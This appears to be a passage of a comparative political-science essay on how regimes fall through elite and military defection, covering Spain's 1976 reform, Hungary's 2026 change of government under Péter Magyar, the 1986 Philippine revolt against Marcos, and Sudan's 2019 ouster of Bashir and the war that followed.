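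Ruth Berins Collier, in *Paths toward Democracy* (1999), argues that organized labor did much more to bring about the transition than this account allows. Strikes were illegal or tightly restricted for most of the dictatorship, yet by official figures the working days lost to them rose from under two million in 1975 to more than twelve million in 1976. In January 1976 strikers shut down the Madrid metro. On 3 March police in the Basque city of Vitoria fired on workers leaving a mass meeting in a church and killed five of them. In Collier's view, such protests destabilized the regime and wrecked the Arias government's plan for a controlled opening, forcing those in power to look for a way out.

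Nancy Bermeo's *Myths of Moderation* (1997) disputes the advice that an opposition should restrain its followers to avoid frightening the elite into a crackdown. Strikes and political killings continued throughout Spain's transition, and the elite went ahead with it anyway. Bermeo's explanation is that leaders can tolerate a great deal of disorder if they expect the radicals to lose the election. She mainly argues that pressure from below did not prevent democracy, whereas Collier makes the stronger claim that it helped cause it.

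The order of events supports much of Collier's argument. The big strikes came between January and March, Arias fell in July, and the bill that went far beyond his plans appeared in September. It is hard to believe the king would have dropped Arias so soon if the country had been quiet.

But some of the insiders' moves came before the strike wave. The king put Fernández-Miranda in charge of the Cortes in December 1975, and proposals containing the main elements of the reform were circulating well before the government drafted its bill. Francoists who wanted an opening had also been quarreling in public with those who did not since at least 1974, so the split preceded the strikes of 1976. Collier could reply that labor unrest had been growing since the 1960s and had helped to produce that quarrel, and there is no obvious date at which to stop tracing the causes back.

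The opposition wanted a clean break under a provisional government, but the strikes did not achieve it. A general strike called for 12 November 1976, six days before the vote, drew large numbers but did not bring the country to a halt. The left then told its supporters to abstain in the referendum of 15 December. According to *Datos comparativos entre los referendum de 1976 y 1978* (1978), a newspaper analysis, 22.28 percent of the electorate abstained and the left's appeal made no real difference. Over 97 percent of the valid votes were in favor.

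The dates therefore suggest that each account explains a different part of the transition. Strikes largely explain why a small reform failed and a large one followed within months. They do not explain why the large one took the form Suárez wanted rather than the opposition's alternative, which he had defeated by the end of the year. Neither account explains much about when the opening began. Spain had many strikes in the early 1970s, but while Franco lived, his government met dissent with prison and, as late as September 1975, firing squads.

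### Péter Magyar leaves the governing circle

Péter Magyar was a lawyer who held posts in Hungarian state bodies and had been married to Judit Varga, Orbán's justice minister until 2023. In February 2024 journalists revealed that the president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Varga, who had countersigned the pardon, withdrew from public life. On the same day Magyar announced he was giving up his state posts and accused senior men in the government of letting two women take the blame.

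He also left the governing party, Fidesz, over what he called a culture of mass corruption, as CBS News reports in *Péter Magyar sworn in as Hungary's prime minister, ending Viktor Orbán's rule*. Few Hungarians had heard of him then. Antena 3's *Péter Magyar a depus jurământul de premier al Ungariei*, which relays The Guardian's coverage, traces his rise to his public account of the inner workings of a system he called rotten. In March he released a recording in which Varga, then still a minister, talked about government aides tampering with evidence in a corruption case. Varga said he had pressured her into saying it.

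That spring he took over a tiny registered party, Tisza, and in June 2024 it won about 30 percent of the vote in the European Parliament election, against 45 percent for Fidesz. On 12 April 2026 it beat Fidesz by 53 percent to 38 in the parliamentary election. *Elections in Hungary* (2026), from the Polish government research centre OSW, reports that Tisza had 138 of the 199 seats with 98.9 percent of the votes counted. When parliament met in May, Tisza held 141 seats, Fidesz and its ally 52, and the far-right Our Homeland party six.

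### How much an insider's departure explains

The economy had given Hungarians reason to vote against the government well before Magyar appeared. WFTV's *Hungary's Péter Magyar is set to be sworn in as prime minister*, an Associated Press report, cites four years of stagnation and about 17 billion euros in EU money frozen over corruption and the rule of law. Yet in early 2023, when inflation passed 25 percent, Fidesz still led the polls comfortably. A bad economy was probably necessary for the 2026 result, but for two years the opposition had been unable to benefit from it.

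The opposition's weakness suited a newcomer. In 2022 six parties, from the left to the former far right, ran together behind Péter Márki-Zay, a small-town mayor, and lost by about 20 points. Like Magyar, Márki-Zay was a churchgoing conservative who attacked corruption, but he had never been part of the system, and he ran alongside politicians whom many voters blamed for the governments before 2010. Magyar refused to ally with any of them. The comparison is imperfect because Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks before the 2022 vote and Orbán campaigned on keeping Hungary out of the war.

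PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) puts turnout at a record 79.5 percent on preliminary figures, up from about 70 percent in 2022. New voters alone cannot explain the result. CBS News puts Tisza's vote at nearly 3.4 million. With 53 percent of the vote for Tisza and 38 percent for Fidesz, that implies about 2.4 million votes for Fidesz, down from about 3.1 million in 2022. Fidesz therefore lost about 700,000 votes even though about 700,000 more people voted. Some of its old supporters had died or stayed at home, but many must have switched, and those were the voters an ex-Fidesz conservative was best placed to reach.

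Magyar's particular contribution was his credibility as an insider. Hungarians had heard accusations of corruption for years from liberals and foreign newspapers, but not from a man who had sat with government ministers. He brought no organization and hardly any senior Fidesz politicians with him, so he had to build Tisza from volunteers. Most of its deputies were new to politics.

Hungary is a poor example of a regime falling because its elite divided. A researcher listing the people whose support Orbán needed in January 2024 would have included Novák and Varga, neither of whom turned against him, but not Magyar. As far as outsiders can tell, the ruling coalition was intact on election day, and Orbán lost because voters left him. The case is still decent evidence that one credible defector from the outer circle can give voters an alternative.

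### Who leaves a ruling party

Quantitative research helps explain why so few others followed. Reuter and Gandhi (2010), in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*, examine undemocratic regimes that rule through a dominant party but still hold multiparty elections. They find that defections become more likely as income declines, and that such parties are most vulnerable when an election coincides with a poor economy. An ambitious minister can then blame the government for the hardship and expect voters to listen, whereas in good years he would give up his post and gain nothing.

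Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, look at individuals instead, using data on 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party. They argue that insiders leave when they become unsure that the regime will keep rewarding them. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, limited access to spoils or lacked formal institutions. A ruler who placates an opposition leader with a committee chairmanship denies it to a loyal member of the ruling party who had expected to get it. Candidates with a personal following or business connections were the most likely to defect, because they could pursue a political career without the party's help.

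This fits the Hungarians who stayed better than it fits Magyar. Orbán had given the opposition almost nothing, so loyal members of Fidesz had no need to compete with it for posts. Many of the richest businessmen close to the government lived off public contracts, so they could not easily break with it. Magyar had neither a following nor a fortune when he left. The same logic applies to Spain, where the government gave members of the Cortes reasons to believe they would do tolerably well under the new rules, and most of them voted for the reform.

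Candidates for a party list rank far below the members of a ruling coalition, and the Russian regime survived all of these defections. It also survived a loss of voters. For *Who Defects?*, Hale and Colton interviewed the same Russians repeatedly between 2008 and 2012, as support for the ruling party fell. Some had changed their opinions, but others left because they saw people around them leaving. The earliest to leave tended to be younger, to have less information of their own, and to be less exposed to social pressure to conform. Something similar may have happened in Hungary after June 2024, when discontented Fidesz voters could see from Tisza's 30 percent how many others there were. Testing this would require a panel survey of Hungarians.

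del Río, in *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies*, lists further conditions that earlier research has linked to defection, among them closer electoral competition, weak bonds within the ruling party and the way it recruits. By most of these standards Fidesz was a hard party to leave. Its founders had known one another since they were students in the 1980s, and Orbán had led it for most of its existence.

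### Whether Hungary was an authoritarian regime

Hungary's change of government counts as authoritarian breakdown only if the country was not a democracy, and scholars disagree about that. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems using surveys of experts, has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since the late 2010s, meaning that it held multiparty elections under conditions that strongly favored the incumbent. In 2022 the European Parliament called it a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy." Others called it a defective or illiberal democracy. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment writes of uprooting years of illiberalism and rebuilding democracy, which leaves open whether the old regime was an autocracy.

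Orbán's behavior on election night is the best argument for calling Hungary under him a democracy. He congratulated Magyar within hours and told his supporters that the result was "painful and clear" (bne IntelliNews, *Viktor Orban concedes loss in Hungary election, congratulates Peter Magyar*, 2026). Many political scientists define democracy as a system in which governments lose elections and leave. Orbán's previous defeat was in 2006, according to Sasipornkarn and Janjevic's *Hungary election* (2026), but he was in opposition then and had no power to give up.

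A country that counts votes honestly can still be an electoral autocracy, because the label describes the conditions under which parties compete, and those can be grossly unfair. Fidesz had filled the courts, the public broadcaster and the regulators with loyalists and had redrawn the constituencies. Kenya's ruling party also accepted defeat, in 2002, but few people conclude from this that Daniel arap Moi had been a democrat. Fidesz would also have gained little by disputing the count, since it trailed by 15 points on a record turnout, Hungary was in the European Union, and the budget was short of EU money. Its response to a half-point Tisza win would have been better evidence about the regime.

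I̶t is therefore safest to treat Hungary as a borderline case.

Orbán's concession also left the loyalty of the police and the army untested. There is no report that he ordered anyone to stop the transfer of power.

### Old rules, new majorities

Tisza won about 70 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote because the electoral system favors the largest party. This gave it the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Fidesz had passed that electoral system itself, and in 2022 it won 135 seats under it with 54 percent of the vote.

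That majority mattered more than Orbán's departure, because his appointees still held the presidency, the prosecution service and much of the judiciary, many of them on long terms. In Poland, the coalition that beat the Law and Justice party in 2023 lacked such a majority and could not override the president's veto, and much of its program to restore the courts stalled. Magyar's government had no such obstacle. By August, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), it was using its constitutional majority to dismantle the institutions on which Orbán's system had rested. Euronews' *Tartósnak épült, hónapok alatt omlott össze* (2026) reported that the system had been built to last but collapsed within months.

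Legal authority was decisive in both countries, but at different stages. Suárez needed it before the election, because without the Cortes's approval he would have had to break Franco's laws and give the generals a reason to defend them. Magyar gained it by winning the election, and needed it afterwards to remove officials whom voters could not vote out. Organization mattered more in Spain, where Suárez could use governors, mayors and the state broadcaster to win a referendum and then an election. Magyar had none of these and relied on what he could credibly tell voters about the insiders he had broken with.

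## The Philippines 1986, a failed plot that became a mass defection

Much of the Philippine army abandoned President Ferdinand Marcos over four days in February 1986, whereas Spain and Hungary changed regimes without any army unit changing sides. The officers who began the revolt had been planning a coup, but Marcos found out before they could launch it. They spent the first two days of the revolt holding out with a few hundred soldiers.

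Marcos won the presidency in 1965 and declared martial law in 1972, near the end of the last term the constitution allowed him. He relied on the armed forces to enforce martial law. He rewarded loyal generals with civilian posts and let them stay on past retirement age, so the officers below them waited years for promotion. In 1982 some of these younger officers, mostly from the military academy's class of 1971, founded the Reform the Armed Forces Movement, or RAM. Neu (2018) found that militaries are more likely to defect when a dictator has threatened their ability to do their job, for example by choosing officers for their loyalty. RAM's complaints fit that finding. Its leaders thought the army had lost all credibility, and one warned before the election that if Marcos rigged it, only the communist insurgents would gain.

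### The election and the plot

Under American pressure, Marcos called a presidential election for 7 February 1986, a year early. His opponent was Corazon Aquino, whose husband, an opposition leader, had been shot dead in 1983 as he got off a plane in Manila. *Turmoil, Transition... Triumph?*, a master's thesis by Jagoe, describes intimidation and widespread irregularities at the polls. Marcos led in the election commission's count, while Aquino led in a rival count by a citizens' group. On 9 February, thirty of the commission's computer technicians walked out to protest attempts to manipulate the results. A week later, Aquino called for civil disobedience at a rally in Manila that may have drawn two million people. No army unit openly broke with Marcos in the days that followed.

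RAM had been preparing its own coup since late 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos's fall*, published a week after he fled, draws on interviews with the plotters. They meant to storm the presidential palace at 2 a.m. on Sunday 23 February, capture Marcos and make him step down. Colonel Gregorio Honasan, their main strategist, admitted that the attack would have been "a wipe-out" because Marcos had reinforced the palace. He thought RAM would have won anyway, because the country would have seen soldiers ready to die for it.

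Up to 15 officers at a time had attended the planning sessions, and a palace security officer whom the plotters tried to recruit reported the plot to his superiors. Honasan later hinted that RAM had leaked the plan on purpose, to force an open split in the army. Lieutenant Colonel Eduardo Kapunan, another RAM founder, blamed a security leak. Kapunan's version is easier to believe, because once the plan was out, both men first thought of scattering their forces and holding out in the far north.

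### Four days in February

On the morning of Saturday 22 February, Defense Minister Juan Ponce Enrile learned that the government had arrested men from his own security staff. By lunchtime Honasan, who was his security chief, and Kapunan had told him that the plot was lost. Enrile decided to make a stand at Camp Aguinaldo, the military headquarters in Metro Manila, where he had his office. He telephoned General Fidel Ramos, the armed forces' vice chief of staff and head of the Constabulary, a militarized police force, and Ramos agreed to join him. At 6:45 p.m. they told reporters that they had withdrawn their support from Marcos. That night Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, went on the Catholic station Radio Veritas and asked people to go to the camps and protect them.

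Enrile said he acted because Marcos was about to round up opposition figures on a false charge of plotting a coup. According to other accounts, Enrile was part of the real plot and was meant to control the planned junta from behind the scenes.

On Sunday Marcos's troops put artillery within range of the rebels but did not fire. Hundreds of thousands of people filled EDSA, the highway between Camp Aguinaldo and Ramos's headquarters at Camp Crame. That afternoon they stopped a column of marines in armored vehicles by kneeling and sitting in its path, and its commander turned back. In the evening Marcos telephoned Enrile and offered to have the RAM officers tried and then pardoned, but Enrile stalled.

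On Monday the defenders of Camp Crame expected an assault between five and six in the morning. Troops used tear gas to clear a way through the crowd, and marines entered Camp Aguinaldo, which Enrile had left the day before. At 6:09 the crews of five helicopters, who had orders to attack Camp Crame, circled it, then landed and joined the rebels. Later that morning Colonel Braulio Balbas, who commanded the marines in Camp Aguinaldo, received orders to shell Camp Crame. He replied that he was still positioning his guns, and he never fired them. At 9 a.m. Marcos held a press conference to prove that he was still in charge. While he was speaking, the government channel went black because the rebels had captured it.

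Early on Tuesday Paul Laxalt, a US senator close to President Reagan, advised Marcos by telephone to "cut and cut cleanly." Marcos appealed to Enrile once more, proposing a provisional government that Enrile could run as he liked, with Marcos as honorary president until 1987. Enrile declined. Aquino and Marcos took the presidential oath in separate ceremonies that day. At about 9 p.m. American helicopters flew Marcos out of the palace, and he went into exile in Hawaii. Janet Sawin, in *The Fletcher Forum*, puts the death toll for the four days at 16.

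Estimates of the rebels' strength at the start are fairly consistent. Captain Rex Robles, a RAM leader, told The Christian Science Monitor that they had 400 to 500 troops in the first 36 hours, and Enrile appeared to have fewer than 200 with him when he crossed to Camp Crame on Sunday. RAM itself had at most 80 people in Manila. The number who defected later is much less certain. A newspaper article of 24 February, *Filipinos' revolt leaders claim backing of army*, reported the rebels' claim that 90 percent of field commanders in the country's 74 provinces had pledged their support. The rebels had strong reason to exaggerate, and there is no agreed count of defectors to check the claim against.

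### Why officers wait for one another

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is mostly a coordination problem. He interviewed participants in several Ghanaian coup attempts and found that officers wanted to end up on the winning side and badly wanted to avoid a war inside the army. Both aims gave them a reason to do what they expected most other officers to do, as in Przeworski's model. Few simply followed their political sympathies or compared the two sides' firepower.

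The plotters therefore have to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact," and it helps explain why plotters so often seize a broadcasting station, even though it may have little military value. Unlike a private telephone call, a broadcast reaches every commander, and each knows that the others have heard it too. Generals have an advantage over captains and sergeants because their claims to speak for the army are more believable, and Singh finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often.

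Mark Katz, a scholar of revolutions, reached a related conclusion in 2004 from six attempted democratic revolutions, three of which succeeded. In the successful ones, a few key officers defected first and larger defections followed. In *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, Katz (2026) returns to that study's argument that armies abandon a regime mainly to prevent conflict within their own ranks, not because they have come to support democracy. Christoph Dworschak's research, summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, also ties defection to who the security forces think is likely to win.

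In Przeworski's model, all insiders need the same number of companions before defecting is worthwhile, but real officers differ in courage, grievances and how much they have to lose. Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, allow for these differences. Suppose ten commanders, A to J, each defect once a certain number of the others have. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

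| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total who defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2 | 0 | **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **7** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

In case 1, A defects without waiting for anyone. B needs one other defector, so he follows. C needs two, and A and B have already defected. The cascade continues through J, who defects only once all nine of his colleagues have, and the ruler has no commanders left.

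Case 2 changes only B, who now defects only after two others have, instead of one. A defects, B and C each wait for a second defector, and no one else has reason to act. The ruler arrests A. An observer would probably conclude that the army was loyal in case 2 and disloyal in case 1, although nine of the ten commanders have the same threshold in both cases and the average differs by 0.1.

In case 3, G needs seven others to defect first, instead of six. Commanders A to F defect, and then the cascade stops with the army divided six to four. Singh's officers feared this outcome most, and it gives cautious commanders a good reason to wait until they are nearly sure.

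Small changes can also restart a stalled cascade. Suppose that in case 2 somebody lies to B and C that a second commander has joined A, and they believe it and defect. There are now three real defectors, which is enough for D, and the rest follow as in case 1. The claim about 90 percent of field commanders could have worked this way, whether or not it was accurate. Ramos also told soldiers over the radio to stay at their posts and disobey illegal orders, which was a much smaller step for a nervous officer than marching on the palace.

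A serious weakness of the model is that we cannot observe thresholds, and for any outcome we can invent a set that would have produced it. The Philippine case therefore cannot prove the model right. Most of the evidence on what the commanders believed about one another comes from interviews they gave after the outcome was known. Robles, however, did not claim to have foreseen it, and interrupted his explanation of RAM's strategy to say that the whole thing had been "sheer luck."

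It also treats defection as a yes-or-no choice. The helicopter crews changed sides, but Colonel Balbas only stalled, and could have claimed afterwards that he had been loyal all along. Apolte (2022), in *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution*, uses the term "passive defection" for withdrawing loyalty without staging a coup. He argues that mass protest helps security chiefs coordinate on it, which would explain why many regimes have collapsed under protest without a coup. *Disaggregating Defection*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, finds that nonviolent campaigns make shirking and public withdrawals of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more common in violent ones. On that evidence, Balbas's stalling is more typical of nonviolent campaigns than the pilots' change of sides.

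### What the crowd did and what the split did

The rebels probably could not have survived without the crowd on EDSA. By Sunday afternoon they were a few hundred men at most, facing marines, armor and artillery. But an attack would have meant massacring civilians in front of the world's press, and any officer who ordered it would have had to answer for it if Marcos fell. The crowd also gave Ramos time to win over other commanders. He spent many of the roughly 35 hours between the press conference and the landing of the helicopters on the telephone to them. In terms of the example, the crowd lowered the commanders' thresholds for defecting. If every threshold above zero in case 2 falls by one, all ten commanders defect.

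The crowd does not explain why the rebels survived the first night, when it was much smaller and Marcos could have attacked. Many people in the West believed he held back to avoid bloodshed, a view Sawin rejects. On Monday's broadcast he did refuse his chief of staff, General Fabian Ver, permission to attack, but that same morning Balbas was ordered to shell Camp Crame. The order supports Sawin's view, unless Ver's subordinates issued it on their own. Marcos may also have expected the rebels to give in, as his offer of a trial followed by pardons suggests.

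Without the rebels, the crowd would have faced an army that still obeyed orders. Filipinos had protested in huge numbers since the murder of Aquino's husband, and the rally of 16 February may have been as large as anything on EDSA, yet no military unit defected. The comparison is a little unfair, since Aquino's campaign of civil disobedience was less than a week old when the revolt began and might have worn the army down over months. But the events of Monday morning show that troops could get through the crowd if they were willing to use even tear gas. Balbas's refusal to fire then stopped the attack, and the pilots could defect only because Ramos held a place for them to land.

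The military plot and the civilian protests are also hard to separate because each side had been trying to influence the other. RAM had contacts with activist groups long before February. Honasan said he had asked them to step up their civil disobedience a few days before the planned attack. An anonymous RAM member also told The Christian Science Monitor that American monitoring teams had passed the rebels information about troop movements and orders. If so, the rebels were better informed than the commanders deciding whether to join them.

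The timing partly supports the thesis that elite splits come first. RAM existed a year before the murder that brought people into the streets, and it was plotting before the stolen election. But its colonels had no say in who governed, so their discontent divided the army more than the ruling coalition. Enrile and Ramos did belong to the coalition, but neither broke with Marcos publicly until two weeks after the vote, when the arrests left Enrile with little to lose. They were also not soft-liners who had concluded that the regime must liberalize. Enrile had administered martial law, and the junta RAM had in mind would have kept soldiers close to power.

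### The defectors after Marcos

Aquino kept Enrile as defense minister and made Ramos chief of staff. On the first anniversary of the revolt, she praised the soldiers who had been ordered to fire on marchers. "For once in your lives you disobeyed," she told them, according to the Associated Press report *Filipinos Mark Anniversary of 'People Power'*. By then she had faced several plots, some of them by the men who had brought her to power.

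*A Season of Coups*, a paper written during Aquino's first year in office, treats the events of February, July and November 1986 and January 1987 as a series of coups. Marcos loyalists led the July attempt, but Enrile and RAM planned the one in November. Ramos blocked it, and Aquino dismissed Enrile. In August 1987 Honasan attacked the palace and several bases, and more than 50 people died. A declassified CIA note names him and other RAM leaders from the 1986 revolt as planners of the August attempt. The government's intelligence agents believed that Honasan had planned an earlier attack with Major General Josephus Ramas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aquino Report Cites Plot to Kill Americans, Raid CIA*. Ramas had been Marcos's army commander in 1986, with orders to crush the revolt that Honasan helped start.

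The largest coup attempt came in December 1989, when rebel troops occupied part of Manila's business district. It killed 99 people and drove away investors and tourists. The government offered the rebels humane treatment, and they surrendered in a televised parade.

All of these attempts failed, although RAM had more men and more experience than in February 1986. An officer choosing sides in 1986 had seen a stolen election, heard two of the most senior men in the armed forces renounce the president, and watched civilians shield them. In 1987 and 1989, Ramos and most other senior commanders stood by Aquino, the United States openly backed her, and no comparable crowd came out to protect the plotters. Most officers could reasonably expect her to win, so they had good reason not to join the plotters.

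The aftermath fits a pattern described in Ashley's (2026) article *The Dark Side of Defection*, which compares nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013 in which security forces defected with those in which they did not. Coups and civil wars were significantly more likely after revolutions with defections, and the regimes that followed were less democratic. Ashley, quoted by Katz, calls defectors "fickle and dangerous allies" and attributes these outcomes to their having motives of their own, opportunities to act on them, and weapons. Enrile and Honasan had all three, since they had wanted a share of power, kept their posts under Aquino and could still call on armed followers. Egypt's army likewise let one president fall in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor in 2013.

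Ashley's comparison covers only revolutions that succeeded, so it cannot show that a movement would do better without defectors. Many movements would have failed without them and never entered the data. In Katz's cases, popular movements lost when no part of the army defected. The causation is also uncertain, because armies that already meddle in politics may be more likely both to desert a dictator and to threaten his successor. In that case, the army's habit of meddling would explain the later threat more than the defection would. RAM was plotting against the government before Aquino entered politics, and some of its officers might have plotted against any civilian president.

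The Philippines fits the finding about coups much better than the one about democracy. Aquino survived every coup attempt and left office in 1992, after Ramos won a competitive election to succeed her.

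## Sudan 2019, a ruler removed by the force he built to protect him

The officers who deserted Ferdinand Marcos all belonged to one military, and once enough of them had defected, he had nobody left to send against them. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 to 2019, tried to avoid that problem by keeping several armies and playing them off against one another. The last one he built up was the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force from the western region of Darfur. In April 2019 the RSF's commander joined the generals and the spy chief who removed Bashir, and four years later the RSF went to war with the army.

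### Why Bashir wanted another army

Bashir was a brigadier when he took power in a coup that Islamist politicians had planned, so he knew that officers could bring down a government. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, notes that the army had sided with demonstrators and overthrown the ruler in both 1964 and 1985. Jaafar Nimeiri, the ruler it removed in 1985, had also come from the army and had set up a State Security Organisation, partly to spy on it. Verhoeven (2023), in *Surviving revolution and democratisation*, argues that the generals turned on Nimeiri partly to rein in that organization. His study draws on more than 100 interviews with Sudanese soldiers of every rank, which are better evidence of how the army saw its rivals than of what it did.

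Despite Nimeiri's fate, Bashir and his Islamist allies set up a militia, the Popular Defence Forces, soon after they took power. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Sudan after Bashir*, the National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS) acquired tanks and helicopters and could have put up a serious fight against army units. The paper calls the arrangement "apparently coup-proof."

After South Sudan became independent in 2011 and took most of the country's oil with it, the economy collapsed and protests broke out in the cities. Bashir had less money to buy support, so he relied more on armed men outside the army. The National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS) had already helped save him from a rebel raid on Khartoum in 2008, and it put down the protests of 2012 and 2013. In 2013 the government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from the Janjaweed, Arab militias it had used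 against rebels in Darfur for a decade.

At first the army benefited too. Verhoeven argues that the army let such militias do the worst of the fighting, including ethnic cleansing, so that they bore the legal risk while it kept presenting itself as the builder of the nation. But Bashir also wanted the RSF to counterbalance the army and the NISS, and it suited that purpose because its men were outsiders. Most senior army officers came from the communities along the Nile that had long dominated the state. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was a former livestock trader from Darfur with no standing among the Khartoum elite. Bashir reportedly called him "Himayti" ("my protector"), a pun on his name.

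### Gold and Yemen

The RSF first answered to the NISS. A January 2017 law placed it within the armed forces on paper, but Hemedti dealt directly with the president and the general staff did not control him. The RSF policed Sudan's borders and took part in the gold trade from Darfur to the Gulf. In 2017 it seized the gold-mining area of Jebel Amer from a rival militia leader, and Hemedti's family sold the gold through its own company.

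Hemedti gained at least as much influence abroad as at home. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were fighting in Yemen and needed infantry, which Sudan could supply cheaply. The World Peace Foundation estimated that 7,000 RSF men served there on the Saudi payroll. Hemedti now had foreign patrons who knew him personally and paid him well, so he no longer needed Bashir to pay his men.

Army commanders warned Bashir that he was creating a "state within the state," according to Verhoeven, but he took no interest. They responded by expanding the army's businesses in livestock, telecommunications and foreign exchange, and asked his permission less and less often. The NISS also had companies. By the time the protests began, the three strongest armed organizations in Sudan all had income that Bashir did not control.

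### The removal of Bashir

Protests over bread prices and shortages began in December 2018, and the protesters soon demanded that Bashir resign. Reuters later interviewed a dozen people, including one of the plotters and a member of Bashir's inner circle, to establish what the insiders were doing during the protests.

In February 2017, Bashir reached an understanding with the crown prince of Abu Dhabi that he would root out Islamists in return for financial support, according to an official whom Bashir briefed. The Emirates channelled $7.6 billion to Sudan in the year to March 2018. But Bashir left the Islamists in place because he was afraid to alienate them, and he refused to take sides against Qatar, the Emirates' rival. Three Sudanese officials said that the Emirates halted fuel supplies in December 2018, the month the protests began.

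Salah Gosh, who ran the NISS, started preparing in January for a future without Bashir. Bashir had jailed him in 2012 on suspicion of plotting a coup, then pardoned him and in 2018 put him back in charge of the service. Gosh now visited eight opposition leaders in prison, told them he had come from Abu Dhabi with a promise of fuel, and asked them to support a new political system. On 22 February he announced that Bashir would give up the leadership of the ruling party and not run again in 2020. Bashir told party members the same day that Gosh had exaggerated, but kept Gosh in his post.

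On 6 April protesters set up a camp outside the Defense Ministry, and the NISS did nothing to stop them. Junior army officers defied their superiors and protected the crowd from riot police, so the generals had to worry that the army would split. Verhoeven reports that Bashir ordered units of the Popular Defence Forces to clear the camp, and senior army commanders physically prevented them from deploying. On the night of 10 April Gosh assured Bashir that the camp would be contained or crushed. Bashir went to bed, and when he woke four hours later, regular soldiers had replaced his palace guards. A committee of the defense minister and the heads of the army, intelligence and police had decided to remove him.

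Accounts of Hemedti's part differ. According to Verhoeven, he and Gosh concluded early on that the government was beyond saving, and the army joined them because it feared being outflanked. In the Reuters account, Gosh took the lead and Hemedti joined last. A spokesman for the generals confirmed Gosh's role, although one of Reuters' sources was close to Gosh, who had an obvious interest in being remembered as the man who ended a hated government. On either account, it would be an exaggeration to say that the RSF overthrew Bashir. It had tens of thousands of men and could probably have turned the coup into a battle, but Hemedti chose not to fight for Bashir.

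The timing only partly supports the thesis that elite splits come first. The army had resented the RSF since about the middle of the decade, long before the protests. But the earliest known act of defection is Gosh's prison visit, a few weeks after the protests started. The old rivalry made the insiders likely to abandon Bashir under pressure from the protesters.

The regime survived Bashir's removal, since the men in charge by 11 April were his own security chiefs. CMI, a Norwegian research institute, judged that the new military council "fooled no one." The council's head, Defense Minister Awad Ibn Auf, resigned after a day, and General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan replaced him. Gosh resigned on 13 April, and Hemedti became Burhan's deputy.

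### Killings, a deal and a second coup

The protesters stayed in their camp to demand civilian rule. On 3 June security forces, most of them from the RSF, opened fire and cleared the camp. Opposition medics counted more than 100 dead, while the authorities put the number at 62. The attack did not lead to a change of leader or regime.

The killings changed the balance between the two generals because Hemedti now needed the army's protection. Burhan's council had approved the clearance, and army officers were instrumental in the telecommunications blackout that accompanied it. But the RSF did most of the killing in public, so Western diplomats avoided Hemedti and he risked prosecution under a civilian government. Verhoeven thinks the army may have set a trap by encouraging the RSF to attack and promising support that it only partly provided. That is hard to prove, and people in the army and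 the NISS had good reason to blame the RSF.

On 17 August the generals and the protest movement signed a power-sharing agreement, which Crisis Group's *Safeguarding Sudan's Revolution* (2019) described as the best available path to reform. It created a council of soldiers and civilians, initially chaired by Burhan, and a civilian cabinet under the economist Abdalla Hamdok. The new government later banned Bashir's party. Although Burhan was still the leader, this time the regime had changed, at least formally, because people from outside the old ruling group now held office and had a say in who governed.

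Burhan used the next two years to weaken the army's rivals. The NISS lost its armed wing, many of its businesses and its name. The generals also supported tighter regulation of gold and a withdrawal from Yemen, both of which threatened Hemedti's income. Meanwhile, civilian ministers tried to take control of the army's companies, and a committee with powers of arrest and expropriation pursued people tied to the old government. Under the agreement, a civilian would eventually replace Burhan as chair. Verhoeven writes that Burhan became convinced that the revolutionaries' real target was the army.

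At dawn on 25 October 2021 the army, the RSF and the renamed intelligence service arrested Hamdok and other politicians. Burhan suspended the civilian institutions and said he was preventing a civil war. He remained leader, but the regime of August 2019 had ended after a little over two years. Anyone who thinks the generals never gave up real power could reasonably say that the regime had not changed either.

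### The war between the army and the RSF

Burhan and Hemedti had joined forces against the civilians but had not settled which of them commanded the other. An agreement to restore civilian government required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. GIGA, a German research institute, puts this dispute at the core of the fighting that broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023.

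Both sides had been preparing. Two military sources told Abdelaziz, Eltahir and Lewis of Reuters that the air force had studied the location of RSF camps for more than a week, while the RSF moved more and more gunmen into Khartoum. In *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, Matthews interprets 15 April as a failed coup by Hemedti that turned into a civil war. The preparations are consistent with that reading, but they would also be expected if each commander thought the other was about to strike.

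Burhan and his regime stayed in power when the war began, but his government had to leave the capital and ran what it could from Port Sudan. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025. allAfrica's *The Sudanese Revolution Seven Years On* reported that a year later the army controlled the center, north and east, while the RSF held the west. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

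SWP's *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* notes that it was unusual for a war to start at the center of the repressive apparatus, between two forces of almost equal strength. That rough equality had been useful to Bashir because a commander who rebelled could not count on beating the others. After his removal, nobody had authority over Burhan and Hemedti, and neither could win quickly because their forces were so evenly matched.

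### What counterbalancing does elsewhere

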